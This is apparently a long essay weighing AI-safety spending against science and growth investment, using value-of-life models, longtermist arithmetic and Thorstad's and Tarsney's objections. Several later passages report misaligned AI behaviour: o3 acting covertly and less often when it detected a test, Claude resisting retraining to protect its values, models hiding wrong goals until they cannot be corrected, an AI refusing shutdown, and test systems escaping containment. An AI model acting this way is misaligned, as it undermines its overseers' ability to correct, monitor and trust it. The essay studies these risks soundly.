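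A $100 million science grant is about 1/3,600 of a year's spending on science, and Clancy credits science with about a quarter of technological progress. If the grant were as productive as average science spending, it would move technology forward by about 1/14,400 of a year, or 36 minutes. If the whole world moved forward together and so spent 36 fewer minutes exposed to a 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe would fall by roughly one in 14 million. In the earlier illustration, which assumed a 5% risk, a $100 million safety grant reduced that chance by one in two million.

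The 0.1% hazard and the safety grant's share of the risk are both invented, so these figures don't show that safety work is seven times better. If the safety grant achieved only a tenth of the assumed effect, the science grant would be slightly better. But the science grant's figure also depends on protection advancing as fast as danger. If protection lags, the extra 36 minutes of progress could increase the risk. A grant for vaccine research or pandemic monitoring depends less on that balance because it mainly speeds up protection.

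### Returns that arrive after the world has changed

On Clancy's figures, a discovery made in 2026 will become useful technology in rich countries around 2046 and reach the average person around 2100. If the current regime has a 2% chance of ending each year, it has a 67% chance of lasting the first 20 years but only a 22% chance of lasting all 74. Clancy's returns already include this discount, and they remain high because billions of people would benefit for many years if the regime lasted.

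The harm could come sooner. An engineered virus could spread around the world in weeks, so the danger from a discovery may arrive as soon as anyone in a leading country can use it. In Clancy's baseline model, the time of perils begins 15 years after the science, and most of the world's benefits begin 59 years after that.

The delay would reduce the returns much more if AI progressed faster. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel implied a roughly 40% chance that its members will agree by 2050 that AGI exists. That is about 2% a year, slightly more than the 1.6% Clancy allows for AI, so the panel's forecast would reduce his returns but leave them large. Someone who thinks AI has an even chance of ending the regime in each decade is assuming a chance of nearly 7% a year. On that view, the regime has a 25% chance of lasting 20 years and about a 0.6% chance of lasting 74 years.

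The return falls even more, because the benefits are less likely to arrive and would last for fewer years before the regime ended. In Clancy's preferred model without perils, 39 of the 69 comes directly from higher incomes. At 7% a year instead of 2%, that part falls to roughly 0.3. A dollar spent on science would then add less well-being through higher incomes than giving the dollar to the person on $50,000. On this calculation, someone confident that AI will soon transform the world has little reason to fund basic research for its ordinary benefits.

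The calculation leaves out everything after the regime ends, when today's science might still be useful. If AI helps doctors and engineers apply discoveries more quickly, the 74 years could shrink to a few. But AI might also make most of the same discoveries itself soon afterwards. If it did research ten times as fast as people do, a year's lead in human science would save it only about five weeks. Clancy assumes that effects after the regime can't be predicted, and he told 80,000 Hours that he is sceptical that AI will produce explosive growth. Someone who shares his doubts has a reason to assume a low yearly chance of leaving the regime, and so to expect more from slow investments.

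If targeted work on AI succeeds, much of its benefit comes from what happens at the end of the current regime, where Clancy stops counting. If that end comes earlier, growth investments that are slow to produce benefits are worth less. A safe transition is no less valuable, but safety researchers have less time to achieve one.

Growth investments vary widely in how long they take to work. Scientists who move to a country with better laboratories can be more productive within a year or two, and a zoning reform can add homes in its first few years. Of Clancy's 74 years, 54 are the time existing technology takes to spread from rich countries to everyone else, rather than the time it takes to turn science into technology. A donor who wants to make people better off but expects AI to change the world soon could therefore pay to get existing vaccines, crops and medicines to people who lack them.

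## What lowering AI risk is worth to people alive now

The benefit to people alive today can justify spending on AI safety. There are more than 8 billion of them, an AI catastrophe could kill most of them, and governments already pay to protect them from much smaller dangers. Longtermists multiply a small fall in the risk of catastrophe by 10¹⁴ future lives or more, which many people find unpersuasive, but the case for spending does not depend on that calculation.

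In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should base their policy on the interests of people alive now. Voters would reject severe sacrifices for people who may never exist, but they accept spending on road safety, which ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify. Starting from Toby Ord's estimates, they put an American's chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. More than half of that 1% comes from Ord's 10% estimate of the risk from AI over the next century, so the 1% figure is no more reliable than other forecasts of AI catastrophe.

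### The price of a 1% risk

Government agencies price safety by looking at how people trade money against small risks, such as how much extra pay they demand for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to escape a one in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the *value of a statistical life*, and American agencies use figures of about $10 million or more.

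Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, applies that figure to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*

1. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person.
2. American output is about $85,000 per person a year, so avoiding the risk is worth more than a year of it.
3. If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, people could spread the payment out, at 5–10% of income a year.

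The $100,000 is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk. A programme that removes a hundredth of it is worth $1,000 a person. The $10 million figure is based on people's choices about far smaller risks. Few people could pay that much to escape certain death, so the amount they would pay per unit of risk must eventually fall as the risk grows. But $100,000 is about a year's income, which an average American could still afford if the payments were spread over two decades.

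Jones compares this with Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Americans cut back their economic activity enough to lose nearly 4% of GDP. He suggests that if they accepted that loss to reduce a 0.3% risk, they might spend a similar amount to reduce an AI risk at least as large. He concedes that nobody thinks 4% was the ideal amount. A bigger problem with the comparison is that people knew staying at home would slow the spread of a virus, but nobody knows of a measure that works as reliably against AI.

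### Jones's model

Jones first gives a rough formula, in which s is the share of income that society should spend on reducing the risk:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

He values a life at $10 million, which is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. He sets the risk at 1%. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when everyone spends 1% more on reducing it, and he thinks 0.01 is plausible. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 2% of its income.

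The full model lets effectiveness fall as spending rises. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing each input at random from a range.

| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that money could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
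| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

With the baseline inputs, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across the simulations, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP a year. It is at least 1% of GDP in 65% of simulations and zero in 33%, mostly when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. These results give no weight to future generations. When Jones adds one future generation as large as the present population, spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in 84% of simulations.

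The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the dollar value Jones places on a life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person, but it lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000. The draft of March 2025 appears to compare the benefit with one year's spending instead of ten. If the model includes all ten years of spending, the baseline inputs imply that society should spend nothing, while a risk of 5% implies that it should spend about 8% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so a large programme may still be justified. But the finding that society should spend "at least 1%" of GDP, which the abstract of the published chapter repeats, looks less secure than the simulations suggest.

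### The input with the least behind it

Jones has no data on how much spending would reduce the risk, whereas economists have studied the value of a life for decades and forecasters have at least argued about the risk itself. He assumes that spending a year's GDP, about $29 trillion, would remove half of the removable risk, and then tests almost every other share from none to all.

In his formula, the first billion dollars is also hardly more useful than the thousandth. On the baseline inputs, the first billion lowers the risk by only about 0.00001 percentage points. Real programmes may work quite differently. Further money might achieve little once a few cheap and obvious precautions, such as isolating test systems properly, are in place. Or the first few billion might achieve nothing because researchers have not yet found an approach that works.

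In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a talk from October 2025, Jones said that spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of American GDP, on lowering AI risk was easy to justify, but noted that his simple calculation ignored how effective the spending would be. If each of about 340 million Americans values a one-percentage-point reduction in risk at $100,000, that reduction is worth $34 trillion in total. A $100 billion programme is then worth its cost if it lowers the risk by about 0.003 percentage points, though it could fail to achieve even that.

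Shulman and Thornley list measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They guess that these would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. After discounting at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion, about $517 billion of it for Americans already alive.

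To support the 0.1-point figure, they ask readers to imagine a great many worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They think one in 200 is a better estimate. Imagining these worlds clarifies the claim but adds no evidence for it. Most of the money would go to biology, and AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion, so even if the total is right, we can learn little from it about how much a billion dollars would reduce AI risk.

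### Giving up a tenth of consumption

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner estimate a much larger sum in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They imagine a planner acting for all humanity at the moment when AI takes over the main economic decisions. They assume a 1% chance that the AI's goals are wrong and everyone dies at once and, if that doesn't happen, a 1% chance that its goals go wrong later and everyone dies after 50 years. The planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year forever to eliminate both risks. If AI makes the economy grow by 30% a year and the planner discounts the future at 3%, the figure is 25%.

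The planner measures well-being by the logarithm of consumption. The paper's tables imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be worth nothing. The natural logarithm of 47,000 is about 10.8, and growth adds 10 (30% ÷ 3%), so an average year of the discounted future scores 20.8. A 1% chance of losing everything lowers the expected score by about 0.21 a year. Giving up 19% of consumption lowers it by the same amount, and including the delayed danger raises that share to 25%.

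Nearly half of the 20.8 comes from growth far faster than in any country to date. The planner also counts everyone who will ever live, though it gives less weight to people who live later, so the figure only partly reflects what safety is worth to people alive now. The price is also for removing the danger completely, and if the money could remove only a tenth of it, the planner would pay about 3% of consumption. Growiec and Prettner call current underinvestment in AI safety "colossal". They have shown that safety would be worth a great deal, but to show that society should spend more on it, they would need to estimate how much the spending would reduce the risk.

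### How much risk faster growth is worth

Someone who cares only about the living also has a strong reason to want powerful AI soon, since it might make them rich or cure their diseases. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk those benefits are worth. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. A year of an American's life is currently worth about six times what the average American consumes in a year. Under the model, society should keep using the AI until that ratio reaches ten, when a 1% chance of losing everything cancels a 10% gain in consumption.

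How soon this happens depends on *risk aversion*, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

| Risk aversion | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2%, society should stop using the AI when the ratio reaches five. The ratio is already higher than that, so society should not use the AI at all, whatever its risk aversion.

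The acceptable risk is much higher if AI also extends people's lives. In a second model, society faces the whole risk once, when it adopts the AI. With a risk aversion of 2, it should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth alone, but up to 29% if the AI also halves the death rate, which raises average lifespan from 100 to 200 years. With a risk aversion of 3, the limit rises from 1.9% to 26.5%. The limits rise this much because people who are already comfortable gain far more from another century of life than from extra consumption. Even infinite consumption would raise the limit only from 4.9% to 7.1% if the risk aversion is 2 and the death rate stays the same.

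These limits also depend on how good life already is. Growiec and Prettner's planner, with a risk aversion of 1.5, accepts an immediate risk of at most 0.28% for growth of 30% a year. That is far stricter than Jones's limits for a risk aversion of 2, even though the planner is less risk-averse. When risk aversion is above 1, well-being has a ceiling, however much people consume. On Growiec and Prettner's figures, people already enjoy about 99.5% of the maximum, so growth can add almost nothing to their well-being. On Jones's figures, with a risk aversion of 2, they are at about 86%. Nobody has measured how close people are to such a ceiling, or whether there is one.

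Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person faces the same odds in both cases. Many people would disagree, and they should set lower limits on the risk they accept. These limits may also vary with people's circumstances. As Jones points out, the poor have more to gain from higher consumption than the rich, so they might reasonably accept more risk. The leaders of AI companies may accept more still, and Growiec and Prettner worry that these leaders will decide for everyone.

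A high limit on acceptable risk is an argument against giving up AI, but not against making it safer. Jones leaves safety spending out of this model and notes that it may be best to wait while the risk can still be lowered. A patient who would accept a 29% risk of dying in an operation would still pay for a better surgeon. If AI could double people's lifespans, they would also lose more by dying before it did, so each percentage point of reduced risk would be worth more to them.

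### A break-even against science

Society could spend the same money on growth, so it isn't enough for targeted work to be worth more than it costs. On Clancy's preferred estimate, $1 billion spent on science yields about $70 billion of benefit. If one point of AI risk is worth $34 trillion to Americans, targeted work must match that with a reduction of:

$70 billion ÷ $34 trillion ≈ 0.002 percentage points, or about 1 in 49,000

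This is 1/500 of a 1% risk, and about 1/60 of the 0.12% risk that the sceptics estimated in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration.

The two sides of the division use different units. Clancy counts benefits to people worldwide and measures them against giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000. The $34 trillion covers only Americans and uses the price they put on their own safety. On the scale used earlier to compare science with bed nets, a year of life is worth about $100,000. If the 8 billion people alive today have 40 years left on average, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth about $320 trillion, and targeted work matches science if $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.0002 points. The choice of units moves the threshold by a factor of ten, so only its order of magnitude is meaningful.

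| Effect of $1 billion on the risk | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Jones's baseline assumption, for the first billion | 0.00001 |
| Needed to cover the cost, counting only Americans | 0.00003 |
| Needed to match science, counting everyone alive | 0.0002 |
| Shulman and Thornley's guesses, for all three dangers | 0.00025–0.00125 |
| Earlier illustration: $100 million removes one part in 100,000 of a 5% risk | 0.0005 |
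| Needed to match science, counting only Americans | 0.002 |

The assumed effects in the table differ by a factor of about 100. Under Jones's assumption, targeted work returns less than science and less than it costs. Under Shulman and Thornley's, it returns more than science if benefits to everyone alive are counted, but less if only benefits to Americans are.

The comparison also overstates the value of science if only people now alive matter. On Clancy's figures, a discovery takes about 74 years to reach the average person, and by then most of today's adults will be dead. Much of the $70 billion therefore goes to people not yet born, who are not counted on the AI risk side of the comparison. Bed nets are a stronger alternative because they save people now. If they still cost $4,000 per life saved at that scale, $1 billion would save 250,000 people, or about 0.003% of everyone alive. To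 save as many in expectation, targeted work would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.003 percentage points.

### What the money has bought so far

Growiec and Prettner base their complaint about underinvestment partly on old figures. They cite estimates that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, and that about 400 people were working on alignment in 2022. Coefficient Giving recently granted $160 million to a single organisation, more than three times the 2020 total. The field is still tiny compared with the AI industry, perhaps partly because willing donors may struggle to turn money into research.

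Safety work can change how existing models behave. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason through a set of rules against covert behaviour before acting. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model sometimes detected that it was being tested and acted covertly less often when it did, so part of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

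The evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. The attack on Hugging Face in July showed that a leading company could spend money on safety and still not contain its own test systems. The models involved had weaker safeguards than released ones, so the attack doesn't show that the usual safeguards fail. OpenAI has since made its isolation stricter, which may be worth a great deal, but nobody has measured how much it lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

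Sceptics doubt that we can learn much about more capable systems from any such result. In one common method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give more of the kind they prefer. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Growiec and Prettner report a consensus that the method will not work for AI that surpasses people at every economically valuable task.

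Good behaviour in training can also conceal the wrong goal. Shulman and Thornley describe a model trained to reach a coin at the right-hand end of each level of a video game. When researchers moved the coin, the model ran to the right-hand end anyway. It had looked perfectly trained because the coin had always been there. A more capable system might know that its goal differed from the intended one and hide this by behaving well until people could no longer correct it. There is some evidence that models resist correction. Growiec and Prettner cite a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude acted to protect its existing values from retraining.

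Engineers usually find hidden faults by letting things break, then fix them. Growiec and Prettner argue that this will not work for an AI that has taken control, because such an AI will not let anyone switch it off or reprogram it. The industry's main plan is to have each generation of AI help train and supervise the next, so that no single step is too large. Others think that current machine learning can never produce an AI that is safe in this sense, and want to build systems whose safety people can prove. If they are right, most of today's safety spending barely reduces the risk (its Δp is close to zero). Some critics think it could even increase the risk.

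Success on current models is still relevant evidence, though the sceptics have shown that it is not enough. Every few months, researchers can test whether a method that worked on one generation of models also works on the next. A method that kept working through several large jumps in ability would deserve more trust than one that failed at the first. But the last jump, to a system that could defeat any human response, would remain untested. Isolation and monitoring depend less on a model's goals, so they may be more reliable, at least until the model is clever enough to get round them.

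A donor can put this doubt into the calculation. Suppose that the risk is 5% and that $1 billion pays for methods with a 10% chance of working on the systems that matter. If they work, they remove a hundredth of the risk, and there is a 50% chance that nobody else would have developed them in time:

5% × 10% × 1% × 50% = 0.0025 percentage points

This is just above 0.002, the threshold for matching science when only Americans count. If the chance that the methods carry over is 1% instead of 10%, the result is 0.00025 points, which is below that threshold but still above the worldwide one. All four numbers are invented. Trials on successive generations of models could narrow down the 10%, but no comparable trial could show how much of the risk a working method would remove.

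## How long the effects last

Counting only people now alive leaves out everyone a catastrophe would prevent from being born and most of the benefits of growth to later generations. How much including these people adds to the value of either option depends on how long its effects last. Preventing a catastrophe achieves much less if another one follows a century later, and a discovery made ten years early does little extra good after those ten years.

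### Astronomical waste

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* starts with what is lost when progress is slow. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, every century of delay in settling them would mean 10²³ fewer lives, or roughly 10¹⁴ fewer for every second. Bostrom called this loss astronomical waste, but many writers now use the phrase for the loss extinction would cause, as quotations in the EA Forum entry *Astronomical waste* show.

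Bostrom concludes that faster progress is not the most urgent cause for a utilitarian, even though the figures seem to make it so. A utilitarian wants the greatest total well-being, regardless of who enjoys it or when.

1. Most of the well-being that could ever exist would come after people had settled space.
2. A civilisation spread across the stars could last for billions of years, so a delay of some years or decades would lose a tiny share of its value.
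3. An existential catastrophe would lose nearly all of it.
4. Lowering the chance of catastrophe therefore matters far more than settling space sooner.

If the future would last a billion years, adding one percentage point to the risk of losing it is as bad, in expectation, as losing 10 million years for certain. Bostrom therefore says that a utilitarian should accept a delay of over 10 million years to lower the risk by one percentage point.

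Beckstead agreed that delay matters little by comparison, but in *A Proposed Adjustment to the Astronomical Waste Argument* (2013) he pointed out that events other than catastrophes can also have lasting effects. A reform that makes every later century 1% better than it would otherwise have been is worth about as much as lowering the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, however long the future turns out to be. On this argument, a utilitarian should therefore look for lasting changes of any size, including reductions in existential risk.

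This is a reason to reconsider broad work, but only if its effects are permanent. Better schools or fairer courts might permanently improve civilisation by a small amount, and even a small improvement would be worth a great deal over a billion years.

### When the danger never ends

Bostrom's arithmetic holds only if a civilisation that survives this century goes on surviving. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, uses a model from Toby Ord to show how much depends on this. In the model, every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Somebody funds work that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged.

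1. If humanity gets through this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v ÷ r. With a risk of 20% a century, that is five centuries' worth.
2. The work raises the chance of getting through by f × r. A 10% cut in a 20% risk is two percentage points.
3. The gain is f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v, which here is a tenth of a century's worth.

The gain from a 10% cut in risk doesn't depend on how high the risk is. At 2% a century, surviving would be worth 50 centuries instead of the five it is worth at 20%, but the cut would raise the chance of surviving by only 0.2 percentage points instead of two, so the gain would still be a tenth of a century. Measuring the cut in percentage points gives a worse result for people who think the danger is great, because one point is worth half a century when the risk is 2% but only a twentieth of a century when it is 20%.

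Many longtermists think the danger is great. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad argues that people who hold such views cannot also claim astronomical value for reducing the risk, unless they expect it to fall. Other changes to the model add little to the value. Suppose the risk is 20% per century. If the Nth century is N² times as valuable as the present one, cutting this century's risk to 18% is still worth only 4.5 present centuries. If all centuries are equally valuable, cutting the risk by 90% in every century would gain only 45.

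A fall in the risk changes the result completely. If the risk drops to a low level q after this century, survival is worth v ÷ q, and the gain becomes:

f × r × v ÷ q

With f = 10%, r = 20% and q = 0.1%, the gain is 20 centuries' worth instead of a tenth of one. The astronomical case therefore depends on a time of perils, like the one in Clancy's model, that ends soon. The table shows the gain from the same 10% cut, in centuries of present value, when the risk is 20% a century until the danger passes.

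| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. The one who faces this risk for a weekend should spend heavily on surviving, but the one who faces it for a year is almost certain to die whatever they do and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

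Thorstad's result is less damaging to the case for AI safety than it may look, because even one century of human life is worth a lot. Eight billion people living for 100 years is 800 billion years of life. The $100 million safety grant in the earlier illustration removes one part in 100,000 of the risk, so it is worth 8 million years of life even if the danger stays constant. The same money spent on bed nets saves 25,000 people, or about 1.25 million years if each lives another 50. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be well worth funding. But his model rules out the argument that any reduction, however small, is enough, since a cut of one part in a trillion would be worth less than a year of one person's life.

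### Reasons to expect safer centuries

The astronomer Carl Sagan, who gave the time of perils its name, thought humanity had become powerful without becoming wise, and would be safe once its wisdom caught up with its power. Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither account explains how the risk would fall by a factor of hundreds. A country that acts alone protects only its own citizens, but several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a united humanity would have at most 20 times as much at stake as any of them has now. As for patience, voters may vote out a government that is much more patient than they are.

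Growth might also bring safety, if richer people are willing to pay more for it. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of this argument, danger rises with consumption. Thorstad objects that engineered viruses and rogue AI come from new technology rather than from people buying more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer this objection in their 2024 model by making technology the source of the danger. Thorstad's worry that technology meant for safety can also be dangerous still applies. For example, Ord opposes research on deflecting asteroids because people could use the same methods to steer one towards the Earth.

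Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from all natural causes at about one in 10,000 a century, compared with one in six from all causes over the next century. A colony on Mars would offer little protection against a superintelligent machine that had already taken over the Earth. Settlements many light years apart might offer more, but people will not live that far apart for millennia.

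Thorstad leaves out the argument that matters most to donors worried about AI, which is that AI itself could end the time of perils. Bostrom has suggested that a single authority with advanced AI might manage every other existential risk. The danger of losing control may also be greatest when people first build very capable systems, since trustworthy systems could help supervise their successors. But someone could still build an untrustworthy system later, and an authority strong enough to prevent that forever would itself be dangerous.

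Reducing a temporary danger from AI would not have astronomical value if other dangers stayed high. Suppose AI carries a 10% risk of extinction this century and none afterwards, while everything else carries 5% in every century. Surviving is then worth 20 centuries. A programme that removed a tenth of the AI risk would gain about a fifth of a century, twice the result with constant danger.

None of these arguments makes a safe future likely, but even a small chance of one matters to a donor who goes by expected value. A donor who sees a 5% chance that risk will fall to 0.1% after one century should value the 10% cut at about one century, ten times its value if risk stays constant. A one in 1,000 chance that risk will fall to one in a million a century adds another 20 centuries. Thorstad's objection therefore holds for donors who are sure that risk will stay high, but it has much less force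 for those who merely doubt that it will fall.

### Events that cancel the effect

*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2023) is mainly about averaging over very different futures in this way. Tarsney compares two uses of $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would give people 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Work on existential risk would slightly raise the chance that an intelligent civilisation exists a thousand years from now, and he counts only the benefits after that date.

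Later events can cancel those benefits in two ways. Another catastrophe may destroy the civilisation that the money helped to save. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved or arrived from elsewhere to take its place, so that from then on the money would have made no difference. Let c be the yearly chance of a cancelling event. The chance that the difference still exists after t years is e^(−ct), and it lasts 1 ÷ c years on average. If humanity stays on Earth and enjoys 6 billion years of healthy life every year, the grant is worth:

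p × 6 billion ÷ c healthy years

Here p is the amount by which the grant raises the chance that a civilisation exists a thousand years from now. Tarsney deliberately sets it low. He supposes that if everyone worked only on survival for those thousand years, they could raise the chance by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The grant then does more good than public health only if c is below about 0.000000012, or one cancelling event in 83 million years.

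The requirement is much easier to meet if people spread through the galaxy. Tarsney assumes that they travel at a tenth of the speed of light and that the average star supports 300 million of them. The volume they occupy, and therefore the value at stake, then grows with the cube of time. Under these assumptions, c only has to be below about 0.000135 per year, or one event in 7,400 years.

Both thresholds depend on p. In the earlier illustration, $100 million lowered the risk by one in two million, so $1 million would lower it by one in 200 million. If that whole difference remained after a thousand years, the grant would beat public health even if humanity stayed on Earth, provided cancelling events came less often than about once every 330 years.

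Finally, Tarsney allows for uncertainty about the future itself. He thinks it would be overconfident to give less than a one in 1,000 chance that people settle space, or less than a one in 1,000 chance that, if they do, cancelling events happen as rarely as once in a million years. Together these make a one in a million chance, which is enough to make the grant worth 47 times as much as the health programme. If there is also a one in a million chance that people build computers around the stars, each running minds equivalent to 10²⁵ happy people, the grant is worth over 100 billion times as much. A reviewer of the paper thought the chance of such a scenario might be as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which Tarsney considers overconfident.

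He concludes that longtermism still holds for people who maximise expected value and don't mind where the value comes from. But its advantage may depend on a chain of unlikely assumptions with a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Anyone who refuses to pay in Pascal's mugging has reason to hesitate here too. With more hopeful guesses about p and about space, the relevant probability could be nearer one in 100 million. So two people could accept the whole model and still disagree about whether longtermism is a sensible bet or a case of Pascal's mugging.

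Tarsney also suspects that longtermists should think in thousands or millions of years, not billions. If a cancelling event comes once in 100,000 years, nearly all the value of the grant arrives within the next one or two million years. Long-lasting effects are rarer still for other kinds of work. A later government can undo a reform, or carry it out if nobody has yet, but nobody can undo an extinction. So growth investment aimed at better institutions will usually have a higher c than work that prevents a catastrophe.

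### If civilisation has less than a thousand years

Cowen thinks civilisation probably has less than a thousand years left. His figure of 600 or 700 years implies an average yearly risk of about one in 650, which is 11 times Tarsney's threshold for a humanity that spreads through the galaxy. At that level of risk, and on Tarsney's low estimate of p, public health would be the better choice by a wide margin.

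Cowen's horizon also greatly shortens the delay that Bostrom's comparison would justify. One percentage point of a 650-year future is 6.5 years, so by Bostrom's arithmetic a one-point cut in risk is worth a delay of 6.5 years instead of 10 million. After 26 years, an economy that grows at 2.5% a year instead of 2% is 6.5 years ahead of where it would have been. Someone who shares Cowen's horizon and knows of a policy that raises growth by that much therefore has good reason to prefer it to one that cuts the risk by one point.

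Hardly any donor can buy either of these, however, and the length of the future is less decisive for an ordinary grant. A future of 650 years with 8 billion people contains 5.2 trillion years of life. If a $100 million safety grant lowers the risk by one in two million, it is worth 2.6 million years of life, about twice as much as the bed nets. If the true effect is a quarter of that, the bed nets are worth more. When the future is short, longtermists can't ignore the exact size of a grant's effect.

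It is also hard to keep the expected length of the future down to 650 years. Suppose Cowen is almost certainly right, but civilisation has a one in 1,000 chance of lasting a million years. That chance adds 1,000 years to the expected length of the future, more than doubling it. To keep using 650 years in expected value calculations, Cowen has to be extremely confident about the distant future or refuse to base decisions on remote possibilities, as he seems inclined to do.

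### Bringing progress forward

The same test applies to growth. Ord (2024), in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, imagines a burst of activity that permanently puts all of civilisation a year ahead, including its science, wealth, morals and institutions. If life generally improves over time, people in almost every later year will be better off. Ord also considers what happens when humanity ends, which economists usually don't.

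There are two simple possibilities. The end may have a fixed date, as it would if the Sun or an asteroid caused it. Humanity then skips one year at today's quality of life and gains one at the quality of its final years. Or progress may bring the end forward too, for instance because people discover a weapon that soon kills everyone. In that case humanity goes through the same history minus a year, and the gain turns into a loss:

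End date fixed: gain = (quality in the final year) − (quality now)

End comes a year sooner: loss = (quality now)

If the final years are ten times as good as the present, advancing progress gains the equivalent of nine present years when the end date is fixed and loses one when it isn't. It is therefore worthwhile as long as the chance of a fixed end date is more than 10%. If the final years are only twice as good, the chance has to exceed 50%. Ord thinks this is a promising way to rescue the case for progress, but it relies on the future being much better than the present.

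We can't tell from the historical record which possibility is right, because all the evidence that progress has made people healthier and richer is compatible with progress also having shortened humanity's future. Ord complains that advocates of progress rarely mention the question, partly because economists often assume an infinite future, in which there is always another year to bring forward. He stresses that he isn't claiming that progress is bad.

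This rough calculation uses the earlier estimate that a $100 million science grant moves technology forward by 36 minutes, and assumes, generously, that everything else moves forward with it. If the end date is fixed and the final years are ten times as good as now, the grant adds the equivalent of 5.4 hours of the whole world's life at today's quality, or about 4.9 million person-years. If the end also comes 36 minutes sooner, the grant instead loses about 550,000 person-years. The gain is nearly four times what the bed nets achieve, but Clancy would leave most of it out because he stops counting when the current regime ends.

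The gain from being a year ahead doesn't depend on how long the future lasts. If the final years are ten times as good as now, it is worth nine present years whether humanity lasts a thousand years or a billion. The value of preventing extinction, by contrast, grows with the length of the future, because everything that follows is at stake. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord compares such changes by plotting the value of human life at each moment and measuring the area each change adds under the curve. Summarizing the results in *Summary thread essays on longtermism chapters*, he concludes that pure advances can seldom compete with reducing existential risk, except where value grows exponentially right up to the end, which he considers unlikely over very long periods.

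Progress could also lengthen the future, which is why Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue for hurrying through a dangerous stage. Ord takes this argument seriously but notes that it differs from the argument that progress makes people better off sooner. He sees more hope in advancing some kinds of progress ahead of others, such as institutions ahead of weapons. That is a weaker claim than most advocates of growth want to make, because if bringing some things forward is good but bringing everything forward is bad, the rest of progress must be doing harm. A donor who agrees with him would choose vaccines or better government over cheaper energy for everyone, and would be partway to funding targeted work.

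### Better futures as well as longer ones

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which MacAskill co-wrote, builds on Beckstead's point to argue against ranking acts by existential risk alone. It criticises Bostrom's Maxipok rule, under which people acting for the general good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

The essay divides the value of an act into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it. P′ and K′ are the same quantities after the act.

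Value of the act = (P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K)

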